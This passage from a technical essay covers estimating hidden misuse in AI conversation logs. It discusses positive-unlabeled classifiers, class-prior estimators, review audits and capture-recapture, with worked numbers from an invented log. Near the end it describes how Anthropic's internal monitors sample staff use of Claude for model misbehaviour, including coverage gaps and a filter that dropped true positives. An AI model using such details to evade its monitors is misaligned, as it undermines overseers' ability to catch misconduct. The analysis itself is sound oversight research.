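A cut of 0.5 now flags any conversation with at least a 0.1% chance of misuse, the average across all traffic. Bekker and Davis describe the same effect when developers give the two classes equal total weight instead of equal numbers. The implied cut on the original scale moves from 0.5c to cπ, or from 0.2 to 0.0004 in the log. Dividing the balanced scores by c doesn't fix this, since 0.9993 / 0.4 is about 2.5, which can't be a probability. Before dividing by c, the developer has to undo the balancing by dividing the odds by 2,499.

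An advantage of balancing is that a random sample of 4,000 unlabeled conversations contains only two or three hidden misuse conversations on average, far too few to mislead the classifier much. But 4,000 conversations are too few to represent the variety of ordinary use. A sample of 1,000,000 would contain about 600 hidden misuse conversations alongside the 4,000 labeled ones, and the highest ideal score would be 4,000 / 4,600, or 0.87. The cap on the scores depends on the number of hidden positives per labeled positive in the training data, so it can be low even when the hidden rate is tiny. In the full log, the hidden rate is 0.06% and the cap is 0.4.

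### Hidden malware among Android apps

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems*, tested what happens as this ratio grows. They used 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps and set aside a third of each for testing. In the training data, they hid some of the malware among the benign apps. They then compared ordinary classifiers with corrected ones, which divided each score by an estimate of c before applying a threshold of 0.5.

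The table shows the share of malware each classifier caught. The second column is the highest score an ideal naive classifier could give.

| Hidden per labeled malware app | Highest ideal score | Random forest, uncorrected | Random forest, corrected | Decision tree, uncorrected | Decision tree, corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 44% | 83% | 47% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 14% | 76% | 16% | 63% |
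| 3 | 0.25 | 9% | 72% | 12% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 3% | 65% | 6% | 50% |

Elkan and Noto's result explains most of the collapse. With one hidden app per labeled app, even the most obvious malware should score about 0.5, so small errors decide whether it reaches the threshold. The classifiers caught a little under half. With three hidden apps per labeled app, the ideal score is at most 0.25, and few apps reach the threshold. The invented log has 1.5 hidden conversations per labeled one, which puts it between the first two rows.

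The corrected classifiers also got worse as the ratio grew. The random forest's detection rate fell to 52% when there were eight hidden malicious apps for each labeled one, whereas a perfect correction would have kept it steady. One likely reason is that hiding more malware left fewer labels to learn from. If every ratio used the same training malware, the number of labeled malicious apps fell from about 1,850 at the first ratio to about 410 at the last.

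Dividing by c is equivalent to lowering the cut, which can only increase the share of malware caught. The table leaves out false positive rates, so we can't tell how many false alarms the correction added. It does show that a developer who leaves the cut at 0.5 can miss nearly all the malware. Sun and colleagues found that the corrected and uncorrected classifiers both worked well when only a few apps were hidden.

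Another experiment used a support vector machine and hid six malware families, one at a time, leaving no labeled examples from the hidden family. This breaks the SCAR assumption. The uncorrected classifier's F1 score was zero for the two smallest families. It still worked well for the largest, whose behavior was common in other malware.

### Hidden anomalies among normal images

A more recent experiment showed damage to the ranking itself. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, trained networks to tell normal images from anomalies, defined as images from other classes. For four of their eight data sets, the training data held 4,750 unlabeled images, 250 of them anomalies, plus another 250 labeled anomalies, so c = 0.5 and the hidden rate was 5.3%.

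The experiment compared three versions of one method. DeepSVDD learns from the unlabeled images alone and pulls them towards a central point in the network's internal representation. DeepSAD also pushes the labeled anomalies away from that point, but treats everything unlabeled as normal. PUSVDD changes the training loss to allow for anomalies hidden in the unlabeled data. The table shows the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

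| Images | DeepSVDD: no labels | DeepSAD: unlabeled treated as normal | PUSVDD: corrected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.582 | 0.652 | 0.747 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.803 |
| Photographs (CIFAR100) | 0.587 | 0.594 | 0.637 |
| Bowel tissue (PathMNIST) | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.831 |
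| Retina scans (OCTMNIST) | 0.726 | 0.823 | 0.857 |
| Kidney cells (TissueMNIST) | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.731 |

On four of the eight data sets, adding labels without allowing for hidden anomalies raised the AUC by less than 0.01. The corrected loss did better than DeepSAD on all eight, although the difference on the retina scans was not statistically significant.

Although AUC depends only on ranking, these losses don't contradict Elkan and Noto, whose result is about models that estimate the probability of a label. DeepSAD measures distance from a center, and its training pulls hidden anomalies towards that center while pushing similar labeled ones away. About half of the test anomalies were also of a kind absent from the training data, so SCAR didn't cover them. The unfamiliar kinds can't fully explain the losses, because DeepSAD also trailed on familiar ones, with an AUC of 0.674 against 0.787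 on the house numbers.

Takahashi and colleagues set PUSVDD's hidden rate to 10%, the share of anomalies in the whole training set. That was nearly twice the share among the unlabeled images, so on these data the correction helped even with the rate set too high. But they didn't test DeepSAD on clean unlabeled data, so their results don't show how much of its deficit came from contamination.

Correcting for hidden positives does not always improve results. The same experiment included a standard PU classifier, which beat DeepSAD on only three of the eight data sets. It did especially badly on unfamiliar anomalies, because it had learned a boundary between normal images and the anomalies in its training data.

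Wang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of 17 PU methods gives another reason for caution. No method performed best on every data set and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. On one CIFAR-10 task, the method from *Beyond Myopia* reached 82% accuracy when its settings were chosen using true labels, but 50%, no better than chance, when they were chosen using only positive and unlabeled data. The benchmark doesn't include a naive classifier, so a developer who wants to know what a correction adds has to train one for comparison.

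### When the simple procedure is enough

The naive classifier is an adequate baseline when it is used only to rank conversations for a fixed number of reviews. Detection should also be close to SCAR, since a detector that catches some kinds of misuse more often than others can reverse the ranking. The training sample should contain few hidden misuse conversations for each labeled one, and the model should score only conversations that it didn't train on. If the developer wants to act on a probability, such as by suspending any account that is 95% likely to be breaking the rules, using the naive score also requires a trustworthy value of c.

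The first of several checks for trouble is whether the classifier separates labeled from unlabeled conversations too well. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that these two sets overlap even when the true classes don't, because some unlabeled examples are positive. If labeled conversations outside the training data score around 0.95 without any rebalancing, either detection finds nearly all misuse of that kind or the classifier has learned to use something that distinguishes labeled misuse from hidden misuse, such as an investigator's case number left in the features.

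A developer can check for memorization by comparing the classifier's flag rates on unlabeled conversations it trained on and ones held out of training. If it flags 0.1% of the held-out conversations but only 0.01% of the training ones, and both samples come from the same weeks, it has probably learned to score its own training examples as benign. The developer can also train several classifiers on different random samples of unlabeled traffic and compare the conversations each ranks highest. Each sample contains different hidden misuse, so large disagreements suggest that the ranking depends on which misuse was mislabeled, or that the samples are too small.

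Low measured precision is a less useful warning. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that training a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled data can give an optimal classifier but biased estimates of its performance. The example classifier would flag 3,200 of the log's 4,000 labeled conversations and 9,996 unlabeled ones. Counting every flagged unlabeled conversation as a mistake gives a precision of 24%, but the true figure is 61%.

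Misuse discovered without the detection tools, for instance through user reports, provides a harder test. If the classifier ranks those conversations far below the misuse that the tools found, the ranking itself is wrong, and dividing the scores by c will not fix it.

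## Estimating the hidden misuse rate from positive and unlabeled data

A developer needs the detection rate c to correct a naive classifier's scores, and the hidden rate ρ to work out how many flags are correct. The developer can count its labels, so it can calculate either rate from the other.

Researchers call this task class-prior estimation or mixture proportion estimation. The methods below attempt it using only labeled misuse and unlabeled traffic. They all assume SCAR, so a detector that catches some kinds of misuse more often than others will bias their estimates.

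### Why the data give only an upper limit

Unlabeled traffic is a mixture. If u(x), p(x) and b(x) are the distributions of unlabeled, misuse and benign conversations over the features x, then

u(x) = ρ · p(x) + (1 − ρ) · b(x)

The developer can sample unlabeled traffic, and under SCAR its labeled conversations are a random sample of misuse. The developer has no sample of benign use, so the equation has two unknowns, ρ and b(x).

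For example, suppose the only feature is the kind of request. The table splits the log's traffic into three kinds and gives two ways to fill in what the developer can't see.

| Kind of request | Labeled misuse | Unlabeled | Answer A: misuse | Answer A: benign | Answer B: misuse | Answer B: benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Program that steals passwords | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
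| Question about security flaws | 1,600 | 40,000 | 2,400 | 37,600 | 800 | 39,200 |
| Everything else | 400 | 9,953,000 | 600 | 9,952,400 | 200 | 9,952,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 9,996,000 | 6,000 | 9,990,000 | 2,000 | 9,994,000 |

In both answers, hidden misuse splits 50%, 40% and 10% across the three kinds, just as labeled misuse does, and each row adds up to the observed count. But the hidden rate is 0.06% in answer A and 0.02% in answer B. In answer B, 2,000 of the people who asked for a password-stealing program had a legitimate reason, such as testing their employer's defenses. Collecting more traffic would not show which answer is right, because both predict the same traffic.

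Any number of hidden misuse conversations from 0 to 6,000 fits the table. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* shows that one can always lower the rate by moving some of the misuse distribution into the benign one and rescaling. The number can't exceed 6,000 because half of the hidden conversations must fall in the first row, which has only 3,000 conversations.

That reasoning works for any group S of conversations. Misuse can't exceed the unlabeled traffic in the group, so ρ · p(S) ≤ u(S), and therefore

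ρ ≤ u(S) / p(S)

The group with the smallest ratio gives the tightest limit. The same limit ruled out a detection rate of 0.2 in the first section, because the classifier's flags imply at most 9,996 / 0.8 = 12,495 hidden misuse conversations.

### The assumption that turns the limit into an estimate

Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed a condition in 2010 under which the smallest ratio equals the true rate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) describes this condition, called irreducibility, which requires that the benign distribution not be a mixture that includes the misuse distribution. Answer B violates it because its benign traffic includes 2,000, 1,600 and 400 conversations of the three kinds, which is a scaled copy of the misuse distribution. Removing that copy leaves the benign column of answer A, which has no conversations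 of the first kind and so contains no copy of the misuse distribution.

Irreducibility is a claim about benign users that the data cannot confirm. For misuse detection, it roughly means that some recognizable kind of request comes almost entirely from people breaking the policy. That may be plausible for a request to hide malware from a named victim's antivirus software, but it fails for the dating-app scam, whose text looked like ordinary roleplay. If all misuse were like the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 identical exchanges came from a scam, using the smallest ratio would mean counting all 1,000 as misuse and overestimating the misuse rate tenfold.

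Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that make the rate identifiable, from strongest to weakest:

- The two classes don't overlap at all.
- Some group of examples, defined by particular feature values and known as an anchor set, is purely positive.
- Some more general function of the features picks out such a group.
- The negative distribution is irreducible.

The weaker assumptions are more plausible but give weaker guarantees. Blanchard and colleagues showed that, under irreducibility alone, an estimate may approach the truth arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate. Scott showed in 2015 that an anchor set is enough for the error to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, so quadrupling n halves the error. Blanchard and colleagues' estimator is also impractical because it searches an enormous collection of possible groups. Practical methods estimate the limit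 less directly.

### Averaging the scores of known misuse

Elkan and Noto's estimator is the simplest. An ideal naive classifier gives a score of c to any conversation that is certainly misuse, so the developer estimates c by averaging the classifier's scores on held-out labeled conversations.

This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities and that the classes don't overlap, meaning the features identify every misuse conversation with certainty. When the classes overlap, some labeled conversations resemble benign ones and score below c, which lowers the average and makes hidden misuse look more common than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that unlimited data would not remove this error.

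The three-row example shows how large the error can be, even if answer A is correct and the classifier is ideal. The classifier scores each row by its labeled share, which gives 0.4, 0.038 and 0.00004. The average score over the labeled conversations is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.038 + 0.1 × 0.00004, which is about 0.215. The developer would conclude that detection finds 21.5% of misuse and misses 14,600 conversations, when it actually finds 40% and misses 6,000.

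Taking the highest score instead of the average gives the correct answer, 0.4. Several researchers have proposed this method, which needs only an anchor set. But Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that it is less robust to errors in the scores. If a real classifier scored one unusual conversation at 0.8, the developer would believe only 1,000 misuse conversations had been missed.

### Matching misuse to the traffic

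Another approach multiplies the misuse distribution by a trial rate θ and looks for the θ that brings θ · p(x) closest to the unlabeled distribution. *Convex Formulation of Multiple Instance Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Bags* (2017) sets out the version by du Plessis and Sugiyama, which measures closeness by the Pearson divergence:

½ · Σ u(x) · (θ · p(x)/u(x) − 1)²

The sum runs over all values of x. Setting its slope to zero gives θ = 1 / Σ [p(x)²/u(x)]. In the three-row example, this comes to 0.115%, or about 11,450 hidden conversations. Half of those would have to be requests for password-stealing programs, but the log has only 3,000 unlabeled requests of that kind. The estimate overshoots in the first row because a higher θ fills more of the gap in the other two.

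*Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) shows that this kind of matching systematically overestimates the rate. To correct this, the developer can penalize any θ for which θ · p(x) exceeds u(x) somewhere. With a strict penalty, the example gives 6,000, because any higher number would make θ · p(x) exceed u(x) in the first row. This is the same upper limit as before, so the method needs irreducibility to turn it into an estimate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, still recommend a penalized method and note that one version has a closed-form solution, which the developer can calculate directly.

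Real text doesn't fall into a few categories that can be counted. Du Plessis and Sugiyama found that estimating the two distributions separately and then comparing them often gave a poor estimate of the misuse rate. They instead used a lower bound on the divergence that needs only the averages of an adjustable function over the labeled and unlabeled samples, and tuned the function to make the bound as high as possible. The method's accuracy depends on whether the function is flexible enough to identify where misuse is concentrated.

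### Subtracting misuse until too little is left

Ramaswamy and colleagues choose a trial rate, subtract that share of misuse from the unlabeled distribution, and rescale the remainder to sum to one. The remainder is a valid distribution if the trial rate is no higher than the true rate; otherwise, some kinds of traffic get a negative share. In the example, subtracting 7,000 misuse conversations leaves −500 in the first row.

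The method then measures how far the remainder is from the nearest genuine distribution. This distance stays at zero up to the true rate and rises beyond it, so the estimate is the point where the distance starts to rise. Ramaswamy and colleagues measure the distance without sorting conversations into rows. They summarize each distribution by its kernel mean embedding, which is the average of many smooth measures of similarity between examples.

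Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that some smooth function of the features takes nearly its lowest value on benign examples and a clearly higher average value on positives. This is a weaker form of the anchor set assumption. When the assumption holds exactly, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method doesn't need accurate probabilities from a classifier, but sampling noise blurs the bend in the curve, so the user has to decide how steep the curve must be to count as rising. Ramaswamy and colleagues used rules of thumb to set that threshold and choose the similarity measure.

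Without changes, the published algorithm can't estimate a rate as low as the log's hidden misuse rate. It searches for 1/(1 − ρ) by repeatedly halving the interval from 1 to 10, and stops once the interval is narrower than 0.04. The lowest value it can return is about 1.035, which means a rate of 3.4%, more than 50 times the true rate. A user could make the search finer, but the steps must stay large enough that numerical error in the optimization doesn't obscure the slope.

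Sample size is a harder constraint. The calculation compares every example with every other, and the largest samples in the original tests had 3,200 examples in total. A random sample of 3,200 unlabeled conversations from the log would contain about two cases of hidden misuse.

### Finding the purest group at the top of the ranking

Best bin estimation uses a classifier to decide which groups to examine. Other methods also reduce each example to one score. For instance, *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) takes classifier scores and applies a technique that statisticians use to estimate how many of a large set of hypotheses are true.

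In best bin estimation, the developer runs a naive classifier over held-out labeled and unlabeled conversations. For each possible score cutoff, the developer divides the share of unlabeled conversations above the cutoff by the share of labeled misuse above it. The estimate of the hidden misuse rate is the smallest ratio, after an allowance for sampling error. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* proposed the method in 2021, and *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses it.

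Dividing the mixture equation by the share of misuse above the cut shows what the ratio measures:

ratio = ρ + (1 − ρ) · false positive rate / true positive rate

The ratio equals ρ if there is a cut with some misuse above it and no benign use. The classifier's scores don't have to be probabilities, and it can rank conversations poorly below that cut. If benign conversations also reach the top of the ranking, the second term makes the estimate too high.

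*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* compared the methods on data sets in which half of the unlabeled examples were positive. On film reviews, best bin estimation was off by 1.1 percentage points on average, and Elkan and Noto's method by 12. On a two-class version of the CIFAR photographs, best bin estimation was off by 9.1 points, Elkan and Noto's method by 19.2, and the kernel method by 16.8. The first two methods had an advantage on both data sets because the experimenters used the true classes to decide when to stop training.

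A variant did without that help. It repeatedly estimates the rate, removes that share of the unlabeled examples, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains. This reduced the error to 0.8 points on the reviews and 2.6 points on the photographs.

### What goes wrong when misuse is rare

An error of 0.8 percentage points is small when the true rate is 50%. It is 13 times the log's hidden rate of 0.06%.

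A cut that keeps half of all misuse keeps 3,000 of the 6,000 hidden misuse conversations, and those 3,000 make up 0.03% of unlabeled traffic. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how many of the 9,990,000 benign conversations also score above the cut.

| False positive rate at the cut | Benign conversations above the cut | Estimated ρ | Implied hidden misuse |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 29,970 | 0.66% | 65,900 |
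| 0.03% | 2,997 | 0.12% | 12,000 |
| 0.003% | 300 | 0.066% | 6,600 |
| 0.0003% | 30 | 0.061% | 6,060 |

A false positive rate of 0.03%, or about one benign conversation in 3,300, doubles the estimate. If half of the unlabeled traffic were misuse, the same classifier would raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.03%. To come within 10% of the log's true rate, the classifier must catch half of all misuse and flag at most one benign conversation in 33,000.

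The doubled estimate would also make the classifier's estimated precision at its usual threshold 96% instead of 48%. The developer can't tell which row of the table applies, because measuring the false positive rate requires either confirmed benign examples or the value of ρ, which it is trying to estimate. Having people read a sample of the conversations above the cut would help the developer work out which row applies.

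The published rule makes the problem worse by allowing for sampling error. It adds a penalty to each ratio and picks the cut with the smallest sum. If the developer holds out all 4,000 labels and wants 90% confidence, the penalty is about 2.2% divided by the share of misuse above the cut. The false positive rates in the next table are invented, and the second row shows the log's classifier at its usual threshold.

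| Misuse above the cut | False positive rate | Ratio | Penalty | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.066% | 4.38% | 4.45% |
| 80% | 0.052% | 0.125% | 2.74% | 2.86% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.28% | 2.43% | 2.72% |
| 99% | 2% | 2.08% | 2.21% | 4.29% |

The rule picks the third row and returns 0.28%, almost five times the true rate, even though the first row's estimate is nearly correct. Because the penalty is so much larger than the ratios, the rule favors cuts with plenty of misuse above them, regardless of how impure they are.

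Dropping the penalty is also risky, because the counts are small at very high cuts and the smallest of many noisy ratios tends to be too low. A developer could instead choose the cut on one half of the held-out data and calculate the ratio on the other half. With half of the log's labels and traffic, and half of misuse above the cut, chance would move the estimate by only about 3% of its value. That figure assumes that conversations are independent, which can be far from true, as the earlier example of ten large campaigns shows. Splitting the data also doesn't correct for benign conversations above the cut.

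When misuse is rare, an estimate of its rate can be too low as well as too high. Zhang and colleagues suggest first checking whether the data contain enough positives to detect. They take the share of unlabeled data that a detector flags, subtract an error allowance of 1%, 2% or 5%, and divide by the share of positives flagged. If the result is never above zero, they set the rate to zero. At its usual threshold, the log's classifier flags only 0.1% of unlabeled traffic, which is less than the smallest allowance, so a developer who applied the check at that threshold would conclude that the traffic contained no hidden misuse.

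### How recent tests compare

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover an estimator of this kind at a true rate below 1%. The recent evidence comes from much higher rates, where the errors can still be large.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, applied the kernel method to eight data sets in which 20% of the unlabeled examples were positive:

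| Data set | Estimated rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 21.4% |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 20.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 38.2% |
| SUSY | 22.6% |
| CODRNA | 15.9% |
| IJCNN | 11.3% |
| EPSILON | 15.9% |

The last four are tables of numerical features. Three estimates were within three percentage points of the true value, but one was less than half the true value and another was nearly double. A developer can't tell from its data which kind of error it has made, because in practice it has only the estimates and not the true values.

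Kumagai and colleagues wanted the rate as an input for training a classifier, and their classifier ranked examples about as well with the estimated rates as with the true one. That is reassuring for a developer who only wants a ranking, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know how much misuse they are missing.

### What theory guarantees when the rate is unknown

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove when a developer can train a good classifier from a finite amount of data without learning the misuse rate. They measure a classifier by its error, the share of all traffic that it gets wrong, and compare that error with that of the best classifier in the family the developer has chosen. They use the two-sample design, so the unknown rate is π.

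If some classifier in the family makes no errors, the developer doesn't need to know the hidden misuse rate. It can choose the classifier that flags the fewest unlabeled examples among those that flag every labeled positive. The data needed grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, where ε is the error the developer will tolerate and d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns it can fit. But the family is unlikely to contain a perfect classifier, because misuse and benign use can look identical.

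Without a perfect classifier, ignorance of the rate has a cost that no amount of data removes. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can guarantee an error below

max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times the error of the best classifier in the family. At the log's overall misuse rate of 0.1%, this factor is 999.

In the proof, all conversations look identical, and either 0.1% or 99.9% of them are misuse. The labeled and unlabeled samples look the same in both cases, so the developer must flag everything or nothing without knowing which case it is in. Either choice is wrong about 99.9% of traffic in one of the two cases, where the opposite choice would be wrong about only 0.1%. Mansouri and Ben-David also give a method that comes arbitrarily close to the factor, so the result can't be improved in general.

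A real developer is better off than in this worst case, because it can usually rule out that 99.9% of its traffic is misuse. Mansouri and Ben-David also cover a developer with a rough estimate of the misuse rate. This developer minimizes the share of unlabeled traffic it flags plus twice the estimated rate times the share of labeled misuse it misses. If the estimate is k times the true rate, and k is more than one half, the error is at most the larger of 2k − 1 and 1/(2k − 1), times the best possible error, plus a term for sampling error.

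| Estimate relative to the true rate | Factor on the best possible error |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 5 |
| 75% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 200% | 3 |
| 300% | 5 |

An estimate that is twice the true misuse rate weakens the guarantee by a factor of three, but there is no guarantee if the estimate is half the true rate or less.

When misuse is rare, even a guarantee that the error is within a factor of three of the best is weak. Over the whole log, the example classifier misses 2,000 misuse conversations and flags 5,196 benign ones, an error of 0.072%. If it were the best in its family, using an estimate twice too high would guarantee only an error of no more than about 0.22%, which is more than twice the 0.1% error of a classifier that never flags anything.

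Sampling error is a further obstacle. To bring its term, ε, down to 0.01%, a tenth of the overall misuse rate, the theorem requires labeled and unlabeled samples on the order of 1/ε², or 100 million each, and more for a complex family. The log has 4,000 labels. These are worst-case guarantees, and a method may do far better in practice, but the guarantees alone don't justify trusting a classifier on a log like this one.

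When the estimate is uncertain, the bounds suggest that a rate somewhat too high is safer for training by this method than one that is too low. When reporting precision, the developer should err on the low side, because overestimating hidden misuse makes false alarms look like correct detections.

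## Checking the hidden rate by reviewing unlabeled traffic

Estimates made from labels and traffic alone are inaccurate when benign conversations look like misuse. A developer can avoid this problem by having people read some of the unlabeled traffic and count the misuse they find. This requires neither SCAR nor a classifier, but misuse is so rare that reviewers must read many harmless conversations to find any.

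### A random sample

In the simplest audit, the developer randomly samples unlabeled conversations, and reviewers judge each one against the policy. The share that breaks the policy is an estimate of ρ.

Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. At the log's hidden rate of 0.06%, a sample of 5,000 conversations contains three misuse conversations on average. The chance that it contains none is about 5%, because 0.9994^5,000 is about 0.05. Even if reviewers find exactly three, the developer can't estimate the total precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,200 to about 17,500 hidden misuse conversations.

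The relative standard error is the typical sampling error as a share of the true rate. When misuse is rare, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of cases found. A relative standard error of 20% therefore requires an expected 25 cases, which means about 42,000 reviews.

| Conversations reviewed | Expected finds | Chance of finding none | Relative standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
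| 1,000 | 0.6 | 55% | 129% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 42,000 | 25 | almost zero | 20% |
| 167,000 | 100 | almost zero | 10% |

At two minutes a conversation, 42,000 reviews would take 1,400 hours.

If n reviews turn up no misuse, the developer can still rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 5,000 reviews, this limit is 0.06%, which is also the log's true hidden rate.

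Reviewers may need more than the conversation itself to judge whether it is misuse, as in the dating-app scam, where each exchange looked like ordinary roleplay. They can read the rest of the account for context, but the developer should still draw conversations individually and count only the ones it drew. Only 450 of the roughly 1,000,000 accounts contain hidden misuse, so a sample of 500 whole accounts would have an 80% chance of including none of it, even though it would also contain about 5,000 conversations, at an average of ten per account.

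### Sampling by score

A classifier can direct reviewers to traffic where misuse is more common. The log's classifier flags 9,996 unlabeled conversations, and reading all of them would reveal 4,800 cases of misuse. Reading a random 400 of them would be enough to estimate the total at between about 4,300 and 5,300.

The other 1,200 hidden misuse conversations are among the 9,986,004 that the classifier didn't flag. A random 5,000 of these would contain 0.6 misuse conversations on average, so more often than not reviewers would find none. If they found none, the misuse rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 6,000 conversations. After almost 15,000 reviews, the developer would know only that the log contains between 4,800 and about 10,800 hidden misuse conversations, and that its detection rate is between 27% and 45%.

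Finer groups help, but they still leave a high upper limit on missed misuse. Suppose 900 of the 1,200 missed misuse conversations are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reviewing 1,000 of those would find about nine. The other 9,886,004 conversations score lower, and even if a review of 5,000 of them found no misuse, they could still contain up to about 5,900 misuse conversations. The developer can only lower that limit by reading more low-scoring conversations or by assuming that low scores mean little misuse.

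Jerzy Neyman's standard rule for estimating a total gives each group reviews in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group that is misuse. In the log, this reduces the number of reviews needed for an error of 20% from 42,000 to about 9,100. Only about 400 of those reviews go to flagged conversations, because the unflagged group is a thousand times larger.

That plan relies on the numbers the audit is supposed to find. If the classifier flagged half of hidden misuse instead of 80%, the developer would need about 22,000 reviews. The 20% is also an average over possible samples. Reviewing the 8,700 unflagged conversations would turn up about one case of misuse, and the result would change a lot if it turned up none or two instead.

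The developer has to weight each misuse conversation that reviewers find by the inverse of its chance of being selected for review. Under this plan, one found among the flagged conversations counts as 25 conversations, and one found elsewhere counts as about 1,150. Without weights, about 193 finds in 9,100 reviews would give an estimated rate of 2.1%, 35 times the true rate.

Anthropic samples unevenly when it monitors its staff's use of Claude for signs that the model is misbehaving. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives the sampling rates. One AI monitor reads 25% of the prompts and replies in which common coding agents might take an impactful action. Anthropic also samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use and, less consistently, 0.02% of all traffic. Each detected case would therefore represent 4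 cases in the first stream, 500 in the second and 5,000 in the third, though the last weight is unreliable because the coverage is inconsistent.

The monitoring also excludes some non-coding use. thezvi objects to such gaps and suggests giving every output a small chance of being randomly checked, however harmless it seems. An audit of the hidden rate needs the same rule, because weighting the sample can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

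### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose a reviewer marks a share a of misuse and, by mistake, a share f of benign use. The share of unlabeled conversations that the reviewer marks is then

r = a · ρ + f · (1 − ρ)

A reviewer who catches 90% of misuse and wrongly marks 0.1% of benign use as misuse would mark about 0.154% of the log's unlabeled traffic (0.054% correctly and 0.1% wrongly). That is more than two and a half times the true rate of 0.06%, with almost two false marks for every correct one.

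Solving the equation for ρ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

ρ = (r − f) / (a − f)

Here it gives (0.154% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.06%. But the developer has to know f very accurately. The table shows how the estimate changes if the reviewer's true f is 0.1% and the developer assumes a different value.

| Assumed f | Corrected hidden rate | Implied hidden misuse |
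|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.116% | 11,600 |
| 0.10% | 0.060% | 6,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.004% | 400 |
| 0.20% | below zero | impossible |

A mistake about a does less harm. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to about 6,700.

To measure f to within 20%, the developer would need to see about 25 false marks, which means testing the reviewer on about 25,000 conversations known to be benign. The developer has no such collection. The correction also increases sampling error. Even if the developer knew a and f exactly, 42,000 reviews would give an error of 36% instead of 20%, and reducing the error to 20% would take about 132,000 reviews.

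Having a specialist recheck every marked conversation takes less work. In a sample of 5,000, the first reviewer marks about eight conversations, five of them wrongly, so the specialist can spend an hour on each. If the specialist rejects 99% of the false marks and keeps 95% of the true ones, the share of conversations still marked falls to 0.052%, which is close to the true rate even without a correction. But this works only if the specialist doesn't repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. For example, both might mistake a security researcher's question about malware for misuse.

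A second check can also discard true positives. Anthropic's internal monitoring runs its first-stage alerts through another automated filter. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

To estimate a, the developer can add known misuse to the review queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers mark 180 of 200 such conversations, a is about 90%. However, this tests them only on misuse that somebody has already recognized. If they catch only 60% of hidden misuse, correcting with a = 90% gives a hidden rate of 0.04% instead of 0.06%, and the estimate misses 2,000 hidden conversations.

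### Comparing two detectors

Developers can also estimate hidden misuse from labels they already have, if the labels come from two detectors that work separately. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. They then use the share of marked fish in a second catch to estimate what share of the population they caught the first time.

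Suppose detector A found 3,000 of the log's misuse conversations and detector B found 1,600, with 600 in common. Together they account for all 4,000 labels. A found 600 of B's 1,600, or 37.5%. If A also finds 37.5% of all misuse, then its 3,000 finds imply a total of

3,000 × 1,600 / 600 = 8,000

This gives an estimate of 4,000 hidden conversations, but the log has 6,000. A finds only 30% of all misuse, but it caught a larger share of the misuse that B found because the two detectors tend to catch the same cases. If they caught cases independently, both would have caught about 480 of the same conversations instead of 600.

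This happens even if the detectors share no code or data, as long as some misuse is easier for both to find. In the next table, half of the misuse is crude and half is careful, and each detector is three times as likely to find a crude conversation as a careful one.

| Kind of misuse | True total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crude | 5,000 | 2,250 | 1,200 | 540 | 5,000 |
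| Careful | 5,000 | 750 | 400 | 60 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 8,000 |

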